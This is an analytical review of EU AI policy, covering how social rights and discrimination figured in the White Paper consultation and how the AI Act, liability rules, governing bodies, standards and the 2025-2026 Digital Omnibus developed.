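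Only six submissions discussed public services in the language of rights, and contributors mostly expected AI to improve these services. A European public health group thought that linking official records on homeless people could reveal patterns in their use of services. The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, however, warned that software for managing hospital waiting times could threaten patients' rights to health and life. An association of French social security institutions wanted all of social security classed as high-risk. Access Now wanted to forbid governments from letting AI alone decide who gets essential services.

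Niklas and Dencik conclude that social rights were marginal in the debate. Organisations that raised them mostly asked for procedures, such as fair data collection and a way to appeal, and seldom for a different distribution of resources.

The 74 organisations do not represent everyone who replied, because Niklas and Dencik chose them partly for their relevance to social rights. They read almost half of the trade union submissions but only 7 per cent of those from companies. The sample therefore does not show that a fifth of all contributors mentioned social rights. The selection probably made social rights look more prominent than they were, which strengthens the conclusion that they were marginal.

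The study is weaker on why this happened. Niklas and Dencik suggest that the EU has always put building a market first, that technology policy focuses on funding innovation and regulating risk, and that the groups which answer technology consultations tend to specialise in technology. These explanations are plausible, but Niklas and Dencik did not interview officials or contributors, so they could not test them.

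Another possible reason is that the Commission was addressing work in its social policy documents, to which it added an action plan on social rights in 2021. The separation still mattered because the AI Act grew out of the White Paper. The submissions show what organisations told the Commission, but not whom it listened to.

### Discrimination as a manageable risk

Discrimination was the only concern about equality that was prominent in the consultation. Niklas and Dencik (2024), in *Data justice in the "twin objective" of market and risk*, followed it through EU policy documents and public consultations from 2017 to 2023. They found that it had moved from the margins of the debate to the mainstream, but that policymakers treated it as an inevitable risk of AI that arises in specific situations from technical features of a system. Policymakers assumed that procedures could assess and control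 this risk, and that a market for trustworthy AI would support those procedures.

An employment office might use software to decide which jobseekers get help. If discrimination is a technical risk, the office should check the data for bias, document the system and have an official review its decisions. These steps may well stop the software from ranking women below equally qualified men, but they do not address why the office has too few places on its training courses, or whether it should rank people at all.

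In *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, Dencik (2025) connects this treatment of discrimination with the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. She argues that documents on the risks to fundamental rights concentrate on features such as opacity and biased data, so the remedies are impact assessments, more data collection or "debiasing", all of which let the market in AI keep growing. This argument brings her and Niklas closer to Krarup and Horst, who also see ethics and the single market as parts of one policy. Unlike them, Niklas and Dencik think the combination can "contain and neutralize" criticism.

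That is a claim about effects, and policy documents can support only part of it. They can show that officials turned a broad complaint about injustice into a narrower technical one. Showing that this weakened the critics would require evidence of what the critics did next, such as whether they dropped demands they would otherwise have pursued.

### Which civil society groups are heard

The working paper gives no verdict on how inclusive the debate was. Dencik comes closest to one in a 2025 article, where she writes that digital and human rights organisations dominate civil society's part in debates on data and AI policy, often at the expense of social justice groups, community groups and marginalised people. She thinks this affects what is debated, because these organisations tend to prioritise individual rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, over structural problems such as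 racism and poverty.

Dencik cites research that Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Niklas published in 2019 for the claim about who is heard. They interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations in 2017 and 2018. Digital and consumer rights groups mostly talked about privacy and data protection as matters that concern everyone equally. Groups working with Roma, migrants or poor people talked about racism, police violence and access to services, and treated technology as one part of these older problems.

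Privacy advocates and anti-discrimination groups sometimes wanted opposite things. Privacy advocates generally want to limit how much sensitive data organisations collect. Some anti-discrimination groups wanted governments to collect more data on ethnicity, with safeguards, because without it they could not prove that people were being treated unequally. A policymaker who consulted only the privacy advocates would probably not hear this argument.

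The interviews are good evidence that civil society groups think differently from one another and that it matters which of them take part. Gangadharan and Niklas did not study access to policymakers, so the interviews are weak evidence of which groups policymakers listen to. The HLEG's membership gives Dencik some independent support, since its civil society members included two organisations that specialise in digital technology and one that represents consumers. They also included the trade union confederation, which is neither a digital rights group nor a small community group.

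Gangadharan and Niklas argued for "decentring" technology, which means starting from the injustice a group faces and then asking what part technology plays in it. Dencik draws on this idea. She wants the people most affected to help define the problem, even if the solution has little to do with data. She also wants collective responses, because many harms of data use fall on whole groups and individual consent or complaints cannot address them.

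### What rights and procedures achieve

The case against Dencik's position is that individual rights and dull procedures have protected people who needed protection. In the best example, which Dencik gives herself, NGOs in the Netherlands went to court over SyRI, a data system the government used in welfare, and won on the ground that it infringed human rights. Human rights law had protected people who depend on benefits, although she describes it as centred on the individual and prone to neglect social and economic rights. The ruling also helped campaigners who were demanding broader assessments of AI systems than data protection law requires.

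Dencik notes that trade unions also use data rights to find out how employers manage workers, and to protect workers where employment law is missing or badly enforced. Procedure and distribution are also less separate than the 2021 study implies, since someone who successfully appeals against an automated dismissal keeps their wages, and someone who overturns a wrong decision on benefits gets the money.

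Niklas and Dencik call the policy approach to discrimination "very important" for answering some criticism of AI, and Dencik accepts that some of these measures have been significant. They still object that a procedure only enforces whatever entitlement already exists. An appeal can correct a mistake in someone's benefit payment, but it can't raise a rate that the government has set too low.

Dencik's own alternative also depends partly on law. She cites research which found that workplaces in countries such as Sweden and Germany cope better with data-driven management because co-determination laws or works councils give employees a say in how firms are run. Workers exercise these legal rights together, so her criticism applies mainly to relying on individual rights. She allows that rights could have a place in a collective approach if they served human needs.

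## What became of the mapped bodies and proposals, 2021 to 2026

### High-risk uses

The White Paper's test, under which an application was normally high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky, did not survive into law. The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has two separate routes to high-risk status, and either is enough:

- **products**: the AI system is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside check under existing EU law, as many medical devices must;
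- **listed uses**: the system's intended use appears in Annex III, a list divided into eight areas (biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy).

The hospital software in the White Paper's example would be classified much as before. The software for finding tumours would normally be high-risk as a medical device, and the appointment software would not be high-risk under either route.

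The list closes part of the loophole that the EESC complained about. Software that targets job advertisements is now high-risk in any industry, and so are systems intended to influence how people vote. Other discriminatory advertising is still outside the list. So is software that picks news items for a social media feed, because its makers do not intend it to sway elections. Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but dropped this in negotiations with the Council. The Commission can add new uses to the list on its own, but only within the eight areas. Coverage therefore still depends on sector, and Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to add advertising in general.

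Companies can also claim an exemption for a system whose use is on the list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so most software that scores job applicants does not qualify. The company makes this judgement itself, but has to document it and register the system in an EU database. The Commission was supposed to explain the classification rules by February 2026. It published drafts for consultation on 19 May, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*.

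### Firing, evaluation and emotion recognition

The EESC got nearly everything it had asked for on the classification of AI at work. Annex III covers AI used for hiring, promoting, dismissing, monitoring and evaluating workers, and for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits. The legislators justify this in *Recital 57*, part of the Act's preamble, by the effect on people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. The category is potentially large. In *Pt. 4*, a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) cite an OECD survey in which over 70 per cent of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

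The committee got less of what it wanted on the role of workers. An employer will have to assign a competent person to oversee a high-risk system. It will also have to inform workers and their representatives before using the system, which is weaker than negotiating with them. Recital 92 leaves any duty to consult workers to other EU and national laws, so workers in countries with strong works councils will have more influence than those elsewhere. Most private employers also will not have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers.

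Researchers at the University of Essex object to the approach itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*, they call the employment category progressive but insufficient, even alongside labour law. They argue that the same person is a worker, a consumer and a citizen, but that technology law has mostly protected people as consumers.

Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, have stronger rights. Niklas and Dencik listed an initiative on platform workers' conditions among the Commission's plans for 2021. The initiative became a directive in 2024, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated management, and only a human may decide to close a worker's account. These rules are much closer to what the EESC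 wanted, but they do not cover an ordinary warehouse employee whose manager uses similar software.

The EESC mostly won on emotion recognition. Since 2 February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, and the ban also covers schools and universities. The legislators' reasons resemble the committee's. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) quotes the legislators' doubts about the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability".

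The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and seems to omit inferences about intentions. A call centre may use software to judge its employees' mood from the wording of their emails, but not to detect anger in their voices. It may also analyse its customers' voices for emotion, although that system would count as high-risk.

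The public debate that the White Paper promised on remote biometric identification ended in a partial ban. In 2021, the EDPS and the national data protection authorities asked for a general ban on its use in public places. The legislators banned only live identification by the police, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

### Liability

The EU has largely adopted the 2019 recommendations of the Commission's liability experts to make it easier for victims to prove their claims and to hold producers liable for defects that arise after sale. It has dropped their recommendation to hold operators of dangerous systems liable even when they are not at fault.

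The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates is liable for defects that appear later. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the victim has shown that the claim is probably right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

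The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a driverless car with faulty software breaks someone's leg, the victim can use the new rules against the manufacturer. An applicant turned down for a job because hiring software ranked her unfairly must instead rely on national law and discrimination law.

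In October 2020 Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, much as the experts had. The Commission's proposal of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, was more modest but would still have helped the applicant. Victims would have had to show that somebody was at fault, and courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that autumn.

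Opponents of the proposal thought the new product rules and the AI Act were enough, and that companies should not face a third set of rules before anyone had tried the first two. This argument is reasonable for driverless cars but weaker for hiring, lending and welfare, because the product rules do not cover the typical harms in those areas and most of the AI Act's duties concern how companies build and run systems. Axel Voss, the member who had led Parliament's work on liability since 2020, opposed the withdrawal.

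### The new governing bodies

In 2020 the Commission made AI policy with the help of temporary expert groups and informal meetings of national officials. The AI Act has four permanent bodies at EU level.

| Body | Members | Powers | Nearest counterpart in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems; can investigate and fine | The Commission's digital department |
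| AI Board | One representative per member state | Opinions and recommendations | The national officials who negotiated the Coordinated Plan |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Advice; can alert the AI Office to dangerous models | The HLEG, as a source of expertise |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society and academics, plus five permanent members | Opinions and an annual report | The HLEG, as a meeting of interests |

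Only the AI Office can take decisions that bind companies. It is responsible for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which were barely discussed in 2020. National authorities enforce most of the other rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the EU still has no independent agency of the kind Parliament asked for in 2017.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a large AI company that sells a hiring assistant based on its own model, while a national authority supervises a start-up that builds the same assistant on a licensed model. National authorities also supervise the employers who use either product. The AI Office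 can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

Two of the advisory bodies mapped in the 2020 paper gained formal roles. The EDPS supervises AI that the EU's own institutions use, and the Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on the advisory forum. The EESC and the Committee of the Regions kept their right to give opinions on new laws.

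### Who takes part

The law requires the Commission to appoint an advisory forum that includes industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The HLEG would probably have met the balance requirement, since industry held slightly under half of its seats. The rule prevents a large business majority, but it does not guarantee many seats to the kinds of organisations that had few on the HLEG in 2018. The law's list of members also does not name trade unions.

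The AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code came out in July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission describes the drafting process as open, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and other groups, and says that independent experts chaired the work and wrote the drafts.

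The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl disputed this in April 2025. They found that the model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings. The law itself provides for some inequality. The AI Office may invite developers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics may "support the process".

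Meeting the developers separately made sense, since they knew most about their models and the code would be useless if none of them signed it, but this does not explain why other groups could not have had workshops too. One change in the text concerned the subject Niklas and Dencik had studied. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third draft moved it to a list of optional ones. The sequence is consistent with the critics' account but does not prove that company pressure caused the change.

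Technical standards may matter more than the code. A company that follows the official European standards for high-risk AI can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards at the Commission's request. Its experts join through national standards bodies, and most need an employer who will pay for their time. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. European consumer and trade union organisations can attend and comment but have no vote. The standards bodies answer that they work by consensus and that anyone may comment on a draft. This is true, but it is of limited use to a group without technical staff.

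The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* warns that industry could "slacken rules and widen loopholes" during this stage unless civil society takes an active part. The fund has an interest in saying this because it pays for such advocacy. But its argument fits the Act, because the legislators left so much of the detail to codes, guidelines and standards.

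In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds in 2024. The experts considered greater citizen participation desirable but less likely and less feasible. They also agreed that the regulation's future would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and had very few members from industry, so the survey shows what policymakers, academics and NGOs expected, not what companies expected.

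### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal of 19 November 2025, the European Commission asked Parliament and the Council to postpone and simplify them. The amended law has been in force since 27 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and dismissal, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

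In the law's preamble, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were not ready, and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what the law required. So the standards bodies, which Niklas and Dencik had left off their map, influenced the law's timetable as well as its detail.

The delay may leave some workers without the new protections for years after it ends. A company that puts a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

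The Commission collected written evidence on its digital simplification plans for four weeks in September and October 2025, whereas the consultation on the White Paper had lasted about four months. It published the proposal about five weeks after that period ended, without a full impact assessment. The Commission defended this by saying that the changes were targeted and that it had already heard from companies and others in earlier consultations.

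The official advisers also had little time. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EESC gave its opinion on 18 March, eight days before Parliament adopted its amendments. The Committee of the Regions gave its opinion on 7 May, six weeks after that vote and six days before the Council promised in writing to accept the negotiated text. The Committee's opinion probably came too late to change much.

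More than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. In November, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

Companies got a shorter pause than they wanted, but they gained a change the Commission had not proposed when Parliament and the Council moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission had also wanted to abolish the public register of systems that companies exempt from high-risk status. Civil society, the EDPS and the national data protection authorities objected, and the register stayed.

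Ojanen and colleagues call the Omnibus deregulatory and attribute it to geopolitical competition. Their account fits the delay well, but the same law also bans AI systems made for producing sexual images of people without their consent and gives the AI Office its new inspection powers. It also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Some anti-discrimination groups wanted more such data, but the change only partly gives them this, because the companies hold the data and the wider permission does not require them to look for bias.

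The two streams Niklas and Dencik described, funding for innovation and regulation of risk, both continue. On the day the Commission announced the end of the liability proposal, its president announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI. But the streams are harder to separate than they were in 2020, because the Commission now also presents lighter regulation as a way to support innovation. The Omnibus extends simplified paperwork from small firms to somewhat larger ones and lets the AI Office run a "sandbox", in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them.
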